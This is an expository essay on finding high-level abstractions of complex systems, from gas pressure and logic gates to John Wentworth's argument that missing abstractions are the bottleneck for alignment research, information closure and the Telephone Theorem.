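# Finding High-Level Abstractions of Complex Systems, and Why It May Be the Bottleneck for Explanation

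## High-level descriptions and what they leave out

Physicists describe a gas in a box at two very different levels of detail. A box holding about four litres of gas at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains roughly $10^{23}$ molecules. A complete classical description would list the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ constantly changing numbers. But to calculate how hard the gas pushes on the walls, you need only the number of molecules, the volume of the box, and the molecules' average energy of motion.

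Busza, Cartwright and Guth (2003), in *Kinetic Theory and the Ideal Gas*, derive this in a few lines. Take one molecule of mass $m$ whose speed towards or away from a wall is $v_x$. When it bounces off the wall it transfers a momentum of $2mv_x$. In a short time $\Delta t$ it can reach the wall only if it starts within a distance $v_x \Delta t$ and is heading the right way. For a molecule that could be anywhere in a box of volume $V$, the chance of that is $A v_x \Delta t / 2V$, where $A$ is the area of the wall. Multiplying the two and dividing by the time gives an average force of $m v_x^2 A / V$. Now add up all $N$ molecules. Random motion favours no direction, so $v_x^2$ averages a third of the full $v^2$, and dividing by the area gives the pressure $P$:

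$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3}\, N \left\langle \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets mark an average over the molecules. The equation leaves out individual positions and velocities and, less obviously, the kind of gas. A xenon atom is 33 times as heavy as a helium atom, but $N$ atoms of either exert the same pressure at the same temperature and volume, because the xenon atoms hit the wall $\sqrt{33}$ times less often but deliver $\sqrt{33}$ times as much momentum per hit.

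The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a general reason why so little information can be enough, and Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, builds on it. Nobody who fills the box twice gets the molecules into the same places twice, yet the pressure comes out the same. Whatever differed between the two fillings therefore cannot matter to the pressure. (Collisions also magnify tiny differences so quickly that, after a moment, only a few such totals and averages are any use for prediction.)

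A logic gate is a similar case, except that people built it. A NAND gate is a small circuit of transistors that outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The wires carry continuous voltages, but someone predicting the gate's output can treat 0.01 V and 0.02 V both as 0. In a chip that runs between 0 and 1.2 V, anything under 0.2 V might count as 0 and anything over 1.0 V as 1. Engineers require each gate to output a voltage further inside the permitted band than the next gate needs, so a little noise on the wire doesn't cause an error.

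A street map leaves out potholes, building fronts and water mains. A visitor to New York can still use it to find how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum, by measuring the distance between their symbols on the map and multiplying by the scale.

### Abstractions and queries

In each case, someone can discard most of the information about a system and still answer certain questions about it reliably. An *abstraction* is a high-level description of this kind, or the rule for deriving it from the detail. The *low-level description* is the detailed account the abstraction starts from, such as molecular positions, voltages or the physical streets. A *high-level variable* is a quantity computed from the low-level description, and each of its values stands for many low-level states. Temperature is one, because a vast number of molecular arrangements share the same temperature. The 0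 or 1 on a wire is another. A *query* is a question the description is meant to answer, about either what will happen or what would happen if something were changed.

An *ontology* is the set of things and variables into which a description divides a system, and two ontologies for the same system may have almost nothing in common. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, give schizophrenia as an example. A Freudian account describes it in terms of subconscious desires, modern neuropsychiatry in terms of biophysical faults such as disturbed dopamine signalling, and computational psychiatry in terms of failures of information processing. These accounts are hard to compare directly because they contain different objects, and they even group the symptoms differently.

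Whether an abstraction is any good depends on the queries. Millidge turns this into a formula. Let $x$ be the low-level state, a list of very many numbers about which an observer may be uncertain, with probabilities $p(x)$. Let $a$ be the abstraction, a much shorter list. From $a$ alone, construct the probability distribution over low-level states that agrees with $a$ and otherwise assumes as little as possible. This is the maximum-entropy distribution, written $m(a)$. (For a gas of known average energy it is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution of the physics textbooks.) Then put the same query $Q$ to the real system and to this minimal reconstruction, and measure the gap $D$ between the answers:

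$$\mathcal{L}_Q(x,a) = D\big[\,Q(p(x)) \,\|\, Q(m(a))\,\big]$$

If the gap is zero, the abstraction has lost no information relevant to the query. If the gap is above zero, the abstraction *leaks*, a term Millidge takes from the programmers' saying that all abstractions leak. The score for a set of queries is the average gap, weighted by how likely each query is.

Nearly every useful abstraction outside mathematics and programming omits details that sometimes affect the outcome. Air, methane and carbon dioxide follow the gas law very closely under everyday conditions, but gases follow it less closely when they are cold and dense enough for the size of their molecules and the attraction between them to matter. On a chip, a voltage halfway between the bands for 0 and 1 is neither, and a gate that receives it may behave in a way that no table of 0s and 1s predicts.

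Other failures come from using a description to answer a question it doesn't cover. A street map doesn't show a crew where to dig for a water main. Similarly, the three numbers that fix the pressure of a still gas can't describe wind without another variable, because the same average energy could belong to a hot gas at rest or to a cooler one flowing through a pipe. NASA's *Kinetic Theory of Gases* points out that there is no distinction between random motion and orderly flow at the level of single molecules. They differ only in the large-scale description, where they produce separately measurable pressures.

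The definition also admits summaries that answer only one narrow question. For example, the combined speed of the ten molecules nearest the lid is a perfect summary for someone who wants to know only that speed. Temperature is useful because a single number helps answer many questions, including some that nobody had in mind when the first thermometers were made.

### Idealisation, decomposition and compression

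Philosophers of science usually separate abstraction from idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith with the view that an abstraction leaves features out without asserting anything false. For example, a model of the solar system might give only the planets' positions over time, leaving out details such as the colour of Mars. An idealisation is a deliberate distortion, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless and so gets the wrong answer for how far a puck will slide. Many models involve both. The ideal gas model omits the molecules' positions and treats the molecules as exerting no force on one another except when they collide, which is false of real gases.

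Some philosophers doubt that the line holds in practice. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, examines the maps of the Atlantic floor that the geologist Marie Tharp drew in the 1950s with her colleague Bruce Heezen. Tharp left out the water, and this meant adding falsehoods. Nobody had ever seen the drained sea floor, so she had to invent the shadows, and she stretched the vertical scale forty times relative to the horizontal because the Mid-Atlantic Ridge would otherwise have looked almost flat. Sánchez-Dorado's stronger objection is that omission was only part of what Tharp did. Her data were soundings along scattered ship tracks, so she had to propose a pattern that joined them, filling the gaps with educated guesses. This work revealed the rift valley that runs along the ridge, which later became important evidence for plate tectonics.

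The first objection does little to weaken a definition based on queries. Millidge calls the frictionless plane a good abstraction, even if it is false, whenever friction barely affects the answers wanted. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because the definition gives a way to score an abstraction only after somebody has proposed it, and Tharp's difficulty was proposing one.

Decomposition, or dividing a system into parts, also differs from abstraction. A program may store a user's email address and password in a single record, which has two parts but loses no information. Listing the molecules of a gas is also a decomposition, and it yields the low-level description that the abstraction replaces. A high-level variable doesn't have to correspond to any part. Pressure, for example, is not a property of any single molecule. In practice, decomposition and abstraction often go together.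 An engineer first groups some transistors into a gate, then ignores the exact voltages inside it.

Compression is a closer comparison, since an abstraction is much smaller than what it describes. But unlike an abstraction, the kind of compression used to shrink files for storage must allow every detail to be restored. A compressed file of all the molecular positions would still be enormous, and you would have to unpack it and do the physics to find the pressure. Millidge presents giving up this detail as a departure from classical statistics, where the ideal summary, a *sufficient statistic*, keeps everything the data can reveal about the distribution they came from. Summaries that are both short and complete in this sense exist only for a special family of distributions. For other distributions, descriptions can be short if they don't have to answer most possible queries.

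### Predicting, simulating and explaining

Predicting, simulating and explaining are different activities, and someone who can answer questions about a system may still be unable to say how it works. Predicting means giving a correct answer about what an observer will see. Simulating means running a model that imitates the system's behaviour and reading the answer from the results. Explaining means identifying which components and interactions cause a behaviour, and so being able to say what would happen if someone changed them.

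*Simulation vs. Understanding*, by the quantum chemists Hoffmann and Malrieu, recalls how Descartes and Newton explained the rainbow by the bending and internal reflection of sunlight in water droplets. Anyone can work out from this explanation that the droplets must lie opposite the sun and that the bow never climbs more than about 42 degrees above the horizon. A computer that traced every ray through every droplet of a rainstorm would draw the same arc, but a person watching the screen might not understand why it forms. Hoffmann and Malrieu worry that something similar is happening in their own field. They quote the mathematician René Thom, "To predict is not to explain", and an earlier chemist, Robert Mulliken, who found that as calculations became more accurate the concepts "tended to vanish into thin air".

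*Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the chemical oscillator that drives cell division in early frog embryos, which has a period of about 40 minutes. The detailed model follows the individual reactions, with 5 variables and 13 adjustable parameters. The minimal model replaces one group of reactions with a single S-shaped curve that experimenters have measured directly, which leaves 3 adjustable parameters. Both reproduce the oscillation. Gelens and colleagues then varied the rates at which the cell makes and destroys the protein cyclin B, and checked which pairs of rates were compatible with the correct period. About 2% of the pairs were compatible in the minimal model, compared with about 85% in the detailed model, where the other 11 parameters could nearly always compensate. Getting the period right with the detailed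 model therefore teaches a modeller almost nothing about the two rates.

The minimal model had an extra measurement, the curve, which could make the comparison unfair. Gelens and colleagues reply that giving the detailed model the same curve would not fix it, because all 11 of its internal parameters jointly determine the curve and many combinations of them produce the same one. The minimal model does better because it represents the switch at the level where the measurement is informative. It is an abstraction of the detailed model in the sense used above, because it drops the reactions and keeps what the rest of the system responds to.

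When most of a detailed model's parameters hardly affect its output, the model can predict well without anyone measuring them. For the same reason, a good fit doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism.

Large simulations can still explain the systems they model. Gelens and colleagues cite simulations with hundreds of thousands of protein filaments that explain how structures inside cells assemble themselves, because a handful of measurable parameters govern everything and researchers can explore the whole range of outcomes. They think that existing simulations of entire cells could also yield explanations, but that nobody has yet done the necessary analysis. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* argues that a perfect simulation that ran faster than the real system would be very useful for prediction, but that understanding the larger phenomenon would still require new concepts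 and entities that fit together in reasonably short statements.

Researchers have to come up with the concepts they use to describe a phenomenon because, as Levenstein and colleagues observe, phenomena do not come already divided into discrete entities. Before anyone could look for the mechanism by which certain neurons in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, come to signal an animal's location, somebody had to think of plotting the neurons' firing against the animal's position.

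The three opening examples hide the difficulty of finding the right high-level variables, because in each case people already had them. Experimenters had related the pressure of gases to volume and temperature by the end of the eighteenth century, before anyone had derived the relation from the motion of molecules. Engineers chose 0 and 1 first and then built hardware to suit. Mapmakers have long known what travellers ask. For a bacterium, nobody has such variables to start from. *E. coli* will swim towards sugar, and some people say that it has a goal and some model of its surroundings. But in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the researcher Wentworth pointed out that these people have only simple dynamical models of the cell, and no method for deriving goals or world models from its low-level dynamics. He regards the search for abstractions as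 the main bottleneck in understanding such systems.

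## The argument that missing abstractions are the bottleneck

Wentworth came to this view by thinking about bacteria and financial markets. As he told AXRP, the behaviour that leads people to credit *E. coli* with a goal is simple. A cell that small gets very noisy readings of the sugar around it, so it tracks the concentration over time. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a trayful of cells to a sugar cube, but Wentworth had no way to get from the cell's chemistry to the goal.

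Around the same time, Wentworth was asking what goal a financial market could be said to have. Traders can rarely make a sure profit from a market, and a family of theorems seems to imply that a system nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it were maximising a single measure of value, its utility function. Wentworth looked for the market's utility function and learned that even an ideal market generally has none, because the trades it will accept depend on how it reached its present state. Neural networks presented the same puzzle as the bacteria. People describe them as trying to do things but can't identify the trying in the huge arrays of numbers that make up a network, even though every number is open to inspection.

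To find an agent in any of these systems, researchers first have to say which part is the agent and which part is its surroundings, and physics doesn't define that boundary. Wentworth ran into the problem of abstraction at this step. He thinks abstraction isn't an obvious obstacle at the outset because researchers meet it only several steps into a problem, when they try to say precisely what they are looking for.

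### Robust bottlenecks

Since 2021 Wentworth has written a post each year about his plans for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He expects the plans to go wrong, so he works on *robust bottlenecks*, subproblems that block many different routes to a goal.

*Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* gives the example of someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. Nobody had built one, and the existing theories didn't work, so any particular plan would probably fail. But nearly every plan would benefit from a quick way to make prototypes from unusual materials and from instruments for seeing the fields and charges inside them. Work on these tools might also have drawn attention to the purity of silicon and the surfaces between materials, both of which turned out to be crucial.

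Wentworth gives abstraction the same role in *The Plan*, the 2021 post that began the series. Finding out whether a neural network contains an agent requires a general way to pick subsystems out of a system, and getting an AI to protect trees requires knowing whether anything inside the AI corresponds to what people mean by a tree. He later switched his target from an AI that learns human values to one that accepts correction. His research priorities hardly changed, as he would expect if the bottleneck is the same across different targets.

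Wentworth also points out that two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, arrived at roughly the same problem from very different starting points. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three belong to a small field whose members read one another's work, and Wentworth had followed one of its main institutes for years. A reader of *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) also found no sign of the topic in the titles of Garrabrant's recent posts, and Wentworth replied that he didn't think Garrabrant had published much on it yet.

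### The argument in five steps

Wentworth makes the argument piecemeal, across several posts and the interview. Put in order, it runs:

1. Researchers have, or could get, detailed low-level data about the system or a working simulation of it.
2. Data and simulation do not by themselves give understanding.
3. What is missing is the right high-level variables.
4. The system determines what those variables are, so researchers must discover them and cannot simply choose them.
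5. The same shortage holds back many fields, so a general theory of abstraction would help them all.

Someone could agree that biologists lack the right variables for cells and economists lack them for economies, but still doubt that one theory would supply both sets.

### Data and simulation

The claim that data is not the bottleneck is strongest for neural networks, where a researcher can read every weight and rerun every computation. It is weaker for cells. The detailed model of the frog-embryo oscillator had 13 adjustable parameters for a single circuit, so a biologist could reasonably answer Wentworth that her bottleneck is measurements.

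*The Plan* answers part of this objection with a thought experiment. Suppose you had a scan of a person's brain, body and immediate surroundings, accurate to the atom, and unlimited computing power. You still couldn't calculate what the person wants, because nobody knows what calculation to run. Part of the difficulty would therefore remain however much data you had. But the thought experiment doesn't show that missing abstractions hold work back more than missing data does today, as they must if they are the bottleneck. The two shortages are also hard to separate. For example, discovering the hippocampal neurons that signal location took both recordings and a new idea.

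For many purposes, a working simulation is enough. A chemist who wants the freezing point of a liquid can simulate its molecules and read off the answer. The history of AI also seems to show that good performance doesn't require human concepts. Researchers spent decades building such concepts into their programs, and general learning methods with more computing power kept outperforming them, a pattern the field calls the bitter lesson. But in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth argues that the early researchers failed because they picked their categories without doing the work of discovering good ones. Training later produced better categories, but in a form that people can't read.

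There are two further reasons to want more than a simulation. First, many questions are already in high-level terms. You can't use a simulation of every atom in a garden to predict whether the apple tree will be healthy next year until you have a rule for finding the tree among the atoms and another for what counts as healthy. Second, predictions that only extrapolate from past results tend to fail in new conditions. Wentworth's example is a researcher who trains many neural networks, measures how modular each one is, and fits a curve to the results. The curve will probably work well until an engineer builds something unlike the networks in the sample. Someone who knew why modules form could apply that reasoning to the new case.

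These replies don't rule out relying on prediction for many questions. A good simulation is enough when the question is about something that instruments measure directly and conditions stay within the range already tested.

### Variables, laws and instruments

Even if something conceptual is missing, it might be the laws relating the variables rather than the variables themselves. For example, someone could know that pressure, volume, temperature and the number of molecules are the quantities that matter for a gas without knowing the equation that connects them. Wentworth's main mathematical tool is the natural latent, a variable that you can recover from the separate parts of a system and that makes those parts independent of one another once you know it. He concedes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that natural latents might identify which variables belong in a high-level law but reveal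 little about the law itself.

His account of Newton suggests that variables and the relations between them are discovered together. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration at the same time, and the simple relation $F = ma$ was the sign that he had the right concepts. A list of variables with no known relations between them is therefore a poor place to stop, because the relations are much of the evidence that the list is correct.

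Instruments are another candidate. *The Plan* describes the goal as a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would detect the abstractions in a system and display them in a standard form. Wentworth expects it to do for questions about agents what the thermometer did for the study of heat. But people built thermometers long before anyone could explain temperature by the motion of molecules, so a tool can come before the theory. Wentworth worries about that order because researchers who don't understand a system are usually not measuring what they think they are. Yet his own advice for 1940 puts instruments near the start. The claim that variables are missing holds up best if it also covers the relations between them and the means of measuring them, but this makes it less distinctive, since few scientists would deny that they could use better concepts, laws and instruments.

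### "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology"

Wentworth's slogan for the fourth step came out of a discussion about managing large projects, which he retells in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. One person suggests dividing the work between teams that need to consult each other about only a few things. Say one team collects a pile of rocks, another tests widgets, and they coordinate only on office space. The widget testers then decide to pay someone to remove the rocks, which are in their way, and to install a machine that shakes the whole building. Neither decision affects the allocation of office space, so their manager approves both without asking the other team. The division of work didn't match the ways the two jobs affected each other.

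He thinks scientists often make the same mistake. In neural networks, for instance, researchers decide in advance that single neurons are the units of meaning and then find neurons that are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that they chose the wrong units. (Whether the system alone settles which units are right, or the observer's questions also play a part, is disputed.)

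One of his own tests shows how hard discovery can be. He looked for a very simple world model, called naive Bayes, inside a published set of equations for how *E. coli* steers towards food. In a naive Bayes model, one hidden cause accounts for several otherwise independent observations. The conditions for a match were linear equations, which are easy to solve, but the solution was extremely unstable numerically because the conditions left the match badly underdetermined. He concluded that his definition had omitted constraints that people rely on when they see a cell as an agent, such as the requirement that variables in a world model correspond to things in the world. He may be right, but the result is also what one would expect if the equations contained no single correct world model.

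### When a system looks hopelessly complex

A more basic objection is that some systems may have no good high-level variables. Wentworth used to believe this of living things. As a student, he argued to a professor that evolution had no reason to make organisms understandable, so biologists could take them apart and simulate them but should not expect any deeper understanding. A textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon describing many simple, recurring circuit patterns in cells helped change his mind. He recalls a similar surprise in about 2014 or 2015, when most people assumed that neural networks were inscrutable and Chris Olah, a researcher who expected otherwise, produced pictures of what individual neurons respond to.

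His general answer is that a system looks hopelessly complex to someone who has chosen an ontology without doing the work to discover one. He mentions decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, suppose points are spread evenly over a unit square, and a point is red if its horizontal coordinate $x$ is greater than its vertical coordinate $y$. A tree that can only compare $x$ or $y$ with a fixed number has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. A staircase of $n$ equal steps gets a fraction $1/(4n)$ of the points wrong, so an error of 1% takes 25 steps and an error of 0.1% takes 250. Someone who considered only those comparisons would think the pattern was intricate. With the new variable $d = x - y$, checking whether $d$ is positive classifies every point.

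One reply to *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives an example that seems to resist this treatment. Methanol freezes at −98 °C. A simulation of its molecules will produce that number, but nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96 °C, because the answer depends on too many small interactions. The commenter was answering Wentworth's question of why technical diagrams so often consist of a few boxes joined by lines, and suggested that people draw diagrams of the things they can follow and leave the rest out of the textbooks. This selection also limits Wentworth's evidence, since a book of circuits that biologists have understood can't show what share of a cell's behaviour such circuits explain.

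Another commenter thought that a textbook could explain the freezing point to lower precision, perhaps why it is −98 °C and not −108 °C, by comparing methanol with other molecules. Wentworth can accept this, because he cares much less about small errors than about descriptions that fail outright in some conditions. He supports the distinction with a short piece of mathematics. Let $u(x)$ be how good an outcome $x$ really is, let $v(x)$ be the score someone uses to judge it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $x_v$ be the outcome with the highest score and $x_u$ the outcome that is really best. Then

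$$u(x_v) \;\ge\; v(x_v) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v(x_u) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x_u) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because $x_v$ has the highest score, and the other two use the bound on the difference. Choosing by the score is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best choice, however thoroughly someone searches for high scores.

Problems arise when the limit fails somewhere. In a familiar story about Soviet planning, officials judged a factory by the number of nails it made and got huge numbers of useless tacks. They then judged it by weight and got big, useless lumps of metal. Both measures would have tracked usefulness fairly well in an ordinary factory, but they stopped doing so once managers aimed for them.

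Wentworth's evidence that people can find concepts which don't break down in this way comes from information theory. Imagine engineers who want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They might make sure that the radio emission has zero correlation with the signals, but this isn't enough. If a signal $X$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the radio emits $Y = X^2$, the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can tell whether $X$ is 0. The right quantity to eliminate is the mutual information:

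$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In this example it is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only when the two signals are independent, in which case no eavesdropper can learn anything about the device's signals from the radio alone. This shows that some intuitive concepts have exact versions that survive determined attack, though the concepts biologists or economists need may not be among them.

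The answer about badly chosen ontologies also risks being impossible to refute. If every failure to find a simple description is blamed on the wrong ontology, no failure can count against the belief that a simple description exists. To test the belief, researchers would have to fix the queries and the required accuracy in advance, then see how the error falls as they allow longer descriptions. For a gas at rest, the error in the pressure drops to almost nothing after three numbers. In the staircase example, the error falls only gradually even though a one-variable description exists, so a gradual decline under one ontology proves little. If researchers with complete access to a system tried many unrelated ontologies, including some found by computer search, and saw a gradual decline every time, that would be real evidence against Wentworth, though not proof, since an untried ontology might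 still work. Methanol may already be such a case for anyone who needs the answer to within two degrees.

A good ontology might also exist but be practically impossible to find. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out. The system could work perfectly while its internals looked like pure noise. Someone with the key could describe it briefly, but anyone else would make little progress. He expects evolution and training to avoid such designs because both processes favour solutions that keep working after small changes. If biologists found a similar design in an organism, or AI researchers found one in a trained network, that would be evidence against his optimism about discovery, even if a short description existed.

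### One theory for many fields

The objection to a general theory is that it may be premature. In another reply to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a commenter accused Wentworth of leaping from a few particular cases to the most general principles instead of working up through intermediate ones, an error Francis Bacon warned against. The commenter thought that natural latents lump together things as different as a particular rigid object and the category "tree". Someone else agreed, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

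Wentworth gave this objection some support when he told AXRP that physicists defined force, mass, density and pressure without any theory of abstraction. He argues for having one partly because it would speed up the search for concepts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, spent about ten years on a handful of concepts, and Wentworth thinks a person of that ability comes along once or twice a century. He also argues that engineering works best where a body of theory already exists. Someone in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible would have done better to study materials and the strength of beams than to keep building slightly taller towers.

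The engineering argument supports having a theory of the thing you want to build. It gives less support to a single theory covering cells, markets and networks, and attempts to apply one have mostly disappointed so far. According to *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth and a colleague separately tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose squares switch on and off by simple rules, and basically failed. A narrower attempt on a small image-generating network went well. The same post warned that when theory advances faster than expected but applications lag, the theory may be losing touch with reality.

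Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell next spent three to four months on a more ambitious project, an image editor that would let users alter pictures in ways that felt natural to people by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he reports that it did not work very well and calls the project a major mistake because it taught them so little. He added in a reply that the results were about as good as in the earlier success, but this time they had wanted to do things like move one person's head, whereas before they had settled for moving anything in any natural way.

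They also spent several weeks on fluids. Engineers who simulate a fluid at several scales must choose by hand which summary quantities to carry from one scale to the next, and a working theory of abstraction should provide a way to derive them. This would be a fair test of the general claim, because other people could compare the resulting simulator's accuracy and computing requirements with those of existing ones. By the end of 2024, the project had produced nothing notable.

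A reader asked Wentworth why they didn't work with computational biologists, and he answered that the field has very little theory. The best example of such theory he knew was Alon's book, though he found most of its specifics too narrow for his purposes. Bacon might have seen that narrowness as a virtue, because Alon's circuit patterns hold across many cells without applying to everything. That puts them at the intermediate level from which Bacon thought people should work up to more general principles.

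## When a high-level description predicts: keeping the information that matters

The simplest test of a high-level variable is whether anything in the detail it drops would improve a forecast of its own future. Take a system with four states, A1, A2, B1 and B2, that moves at random once a second. The chance of each move depends only on the present state, which makes the system a *Markov chain*:

| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B1 | to B2 |
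|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose someone records only the letter. The chance that the next letter is A is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 from A1 and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 from A2. From either B1 or B2, it is 0.4. The letters therefore form their own two-state chain, which goes from A to A with probability 0.7 and from B to B with probability 0.6. Someone who knows the full state can't forecast the letters any better than someone who knows only the current letter, however far ahead they look.

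Recording only the number predicts the next number poorly. The chance that the next number is 1 is 0.7 from A1 but 0.3 from B1, and an observer who sees only a 1 can't tell which applies. In the long run A1 and B1 are about equally common, so the best forecast from the present number is close to 50%, although the true chance is never 50%. The full state carries about 0.20 bits of information about the next number, while the present number alone carries less than 0.005. Using earlier numbers as well recovers some of the difference, but never all of it. For predicting the next letter, the present letter alone carries as much information as the full state, about 0.07 bits.

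Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, build on a general form of this test called *information closure*. Let $X_t$ be the full state at time $t$ and $Z_t = f(X_t)$ the high-level variable. Write $X_{\le t}$ for a history up to the present and $Z_{>t}$ for a future. The variable is closed if

$$I(X_{\le t};\, Z_{>t}) = I(Z_{\le t};\, Z_{>t})$$

where $I$ is the mutual information defined earlier. In Millidge's terms, the query is the variable's own future, and a closed variable doesn't leak. For a Markov chain, anyone can check closure by adding up rows, as above. If every state in a group has the same total chance of moving to each other group, the grouping is exact whatever state the system starts in. Mathematicians call this *strong lumpability*.

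A variable can pass the test without being interesting. A single group containing all four states passes, because the system is certain to stay in it. Pure noise also passes, because knowing the full state of the system doesn't help predict it. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) makes a related point, that a macroscopic description can be perfectly consistent with the microscopic one and still add nothing to a causal account. Closure is better used as a requirement for variables that someone already has a reason to care about.

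### Refining the variables until they predict themselves

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore turn that demand into a procedure. Researchers start with the variables they can measure and want to predict. If the past values of these variables improve the forecast beyond what the present values give, a variable is missing, so the researchers look for it and build an instrument to measure it. They stop when the present values are enough. Shalizi and Moore define good macrostates as the states at which this process stops, and they show that for any given starting measurements there is a single coarsest set of states that meets this condition.

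Someone who began by recording only the numbers in the four-state chain would soon notice that earlier numbers improved the forecast. Merging any two states with the same number spoils the forecast, so they would have to add the letter, which gives the full chain. Iron magnets are a real example. A magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields previously applied to it, which looks like a kind of memory. Including the present magnetisation as a variable removes the need for that history.

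The process can also show that a description is too detailed. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction. If an experimenter drew this direction as an arrow, which way it pointed would be arbitrary, because the molecules look the same from both ends. The description can therefore treat opposite arrows as the same state without losing any information about the molecules.

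The time between measurements also matters. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas whose pressure and energy are measured once a year. By the next reading, the molecules' motion has mixed the possible states so thoroughly that the previous one doesn't help predict the small departures from the average.

Shalizi and Moore also measure how efficiently a macrostate predicts, meaning what fraction of the information needed to specify it bears on the future. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87%, bear on the energy a millisecond later. Specifying every molecule takes about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only half of them bear on the state of the gas a nanosecond later. The different time steps favour the molecular description, since nearly 100% of the information about the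 energy would be useful over a nanosecond. They call a coarser description *emergent* when it predicts more efficiently than the finer one.

### Counting molecules

Rosas and colleagues use physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest's simple model of gas spreading between two connected chambers. At each step, one of $n$ molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If the first chamber holds $z$ molecules, the count falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. Both probabilities depend on $z$ but not on which molecules are in the chamber, so the count is closed. The count is a more useful example than a conserved quantity because it changes over time and follows its own law.

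The same reasoning can save a great deal of computing. Some models of refugee movements simulate each person separately, although the agencies using them want to know how many people will reach each camp. Under certain conditions, the vector of head counts is closed, so a program can simulate the counts directly. The computing required then depends mainly on the number of places and hardly at all on the number of people.

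The later paper *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) gives one reason why closed descriptions exist. If you can relabel the molecules without changing the rules of motion, then states that differ only in their labels have the same future, up to relabelling, and merging those states gives a closed variable. Allowing fewer relabellings gives a finer variable, such as one that counts red and blue molecules separately. One system can therefore have many stacked closed levels.

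Rosas tested the idea on a simulated network of 400 on-off units that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. Summaries derived from these symmetries, such as one that recorded only which letter was forming, predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did.

Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. The four-state chain stays in A1 with probability 0.5 and in A2 with probability 0.6, so it lacks the required symmetry, but the letters are still closed.

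Tracking only the count reduces computation most for an observer who has to estimate the state from noisy readings. With 40 molecules in the two chambers there are $2^{40}$ arrangements, and updating a probability for each one after a new reading takes about $2^{80}$ operations. Rosas calculates that a supercomputer doing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need two weeks. The count of molecules in one chamber has only 41 possible values, and updating their probabilities would take the same machine a few femtoseconds. But an observer who adds up the readings before using them loses information, because readings of the same molecule at successive moments can be used to correct one another. Which molecule is which doesn't affect how the true count evolves, but keeping track of it can help someone with imperfect instruments estimate that count.

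### Information at a distance

Closure usually concerns what happens next. Wentworth began his early work on abstraction by asking instead what information survives over long distances or long times. In the four-state chain, none does. The letter is a perfect summary for predicting later letters, but after $n$ seconds the starting letter changes the chance of seeing an A by only $0.3^n$, which is about a quarter of a percentage point after five seconds.

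A gas loses most of its detail faster still. When two molecules collide, a small error in where one hits the other becomes an error in the angle at which it leaves, so the error in its position grows as it flies on. In ordinary air, each collision multiplies the error by a few hundred. An uncertainty of $10^{-20}$ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus, reaches the size of an atom in about four collisions, which takes less than a billionth of a second. Collisions don't change the total energy or the number of molecules, so in a sealed and insulated box, these are the facts about the gas that still help to predict its state a year later.

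Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had independently hoped to build a theory on this observation, explains it in terms of intelligence. Someone predicting a particular molecule's velocity far in the future can improve their forecast by learning physics, until they arrive at the standard probability distribution for a gas of that energy. After that, being somewhat smarter doesn't help, because only a nearly perfect simulation of every molecule would improve the forecast. If concepts such as "tree" or "window" were like energy in this respect, even a very capable mind would have reason to use them.

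Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* generalises from the gas. The name comes from the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the later versions, each depending only on the one before. The theorem is that there are functions $f_n$ for which

$$P(M_0 \mid M_n) = P\big(M_0 \mid f_n(M_n)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad f_n(M_n) \to f_\infty$$

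In words, each version has a summary that keeps everything it reveals about the original, and far down the line these summaries stop changing.

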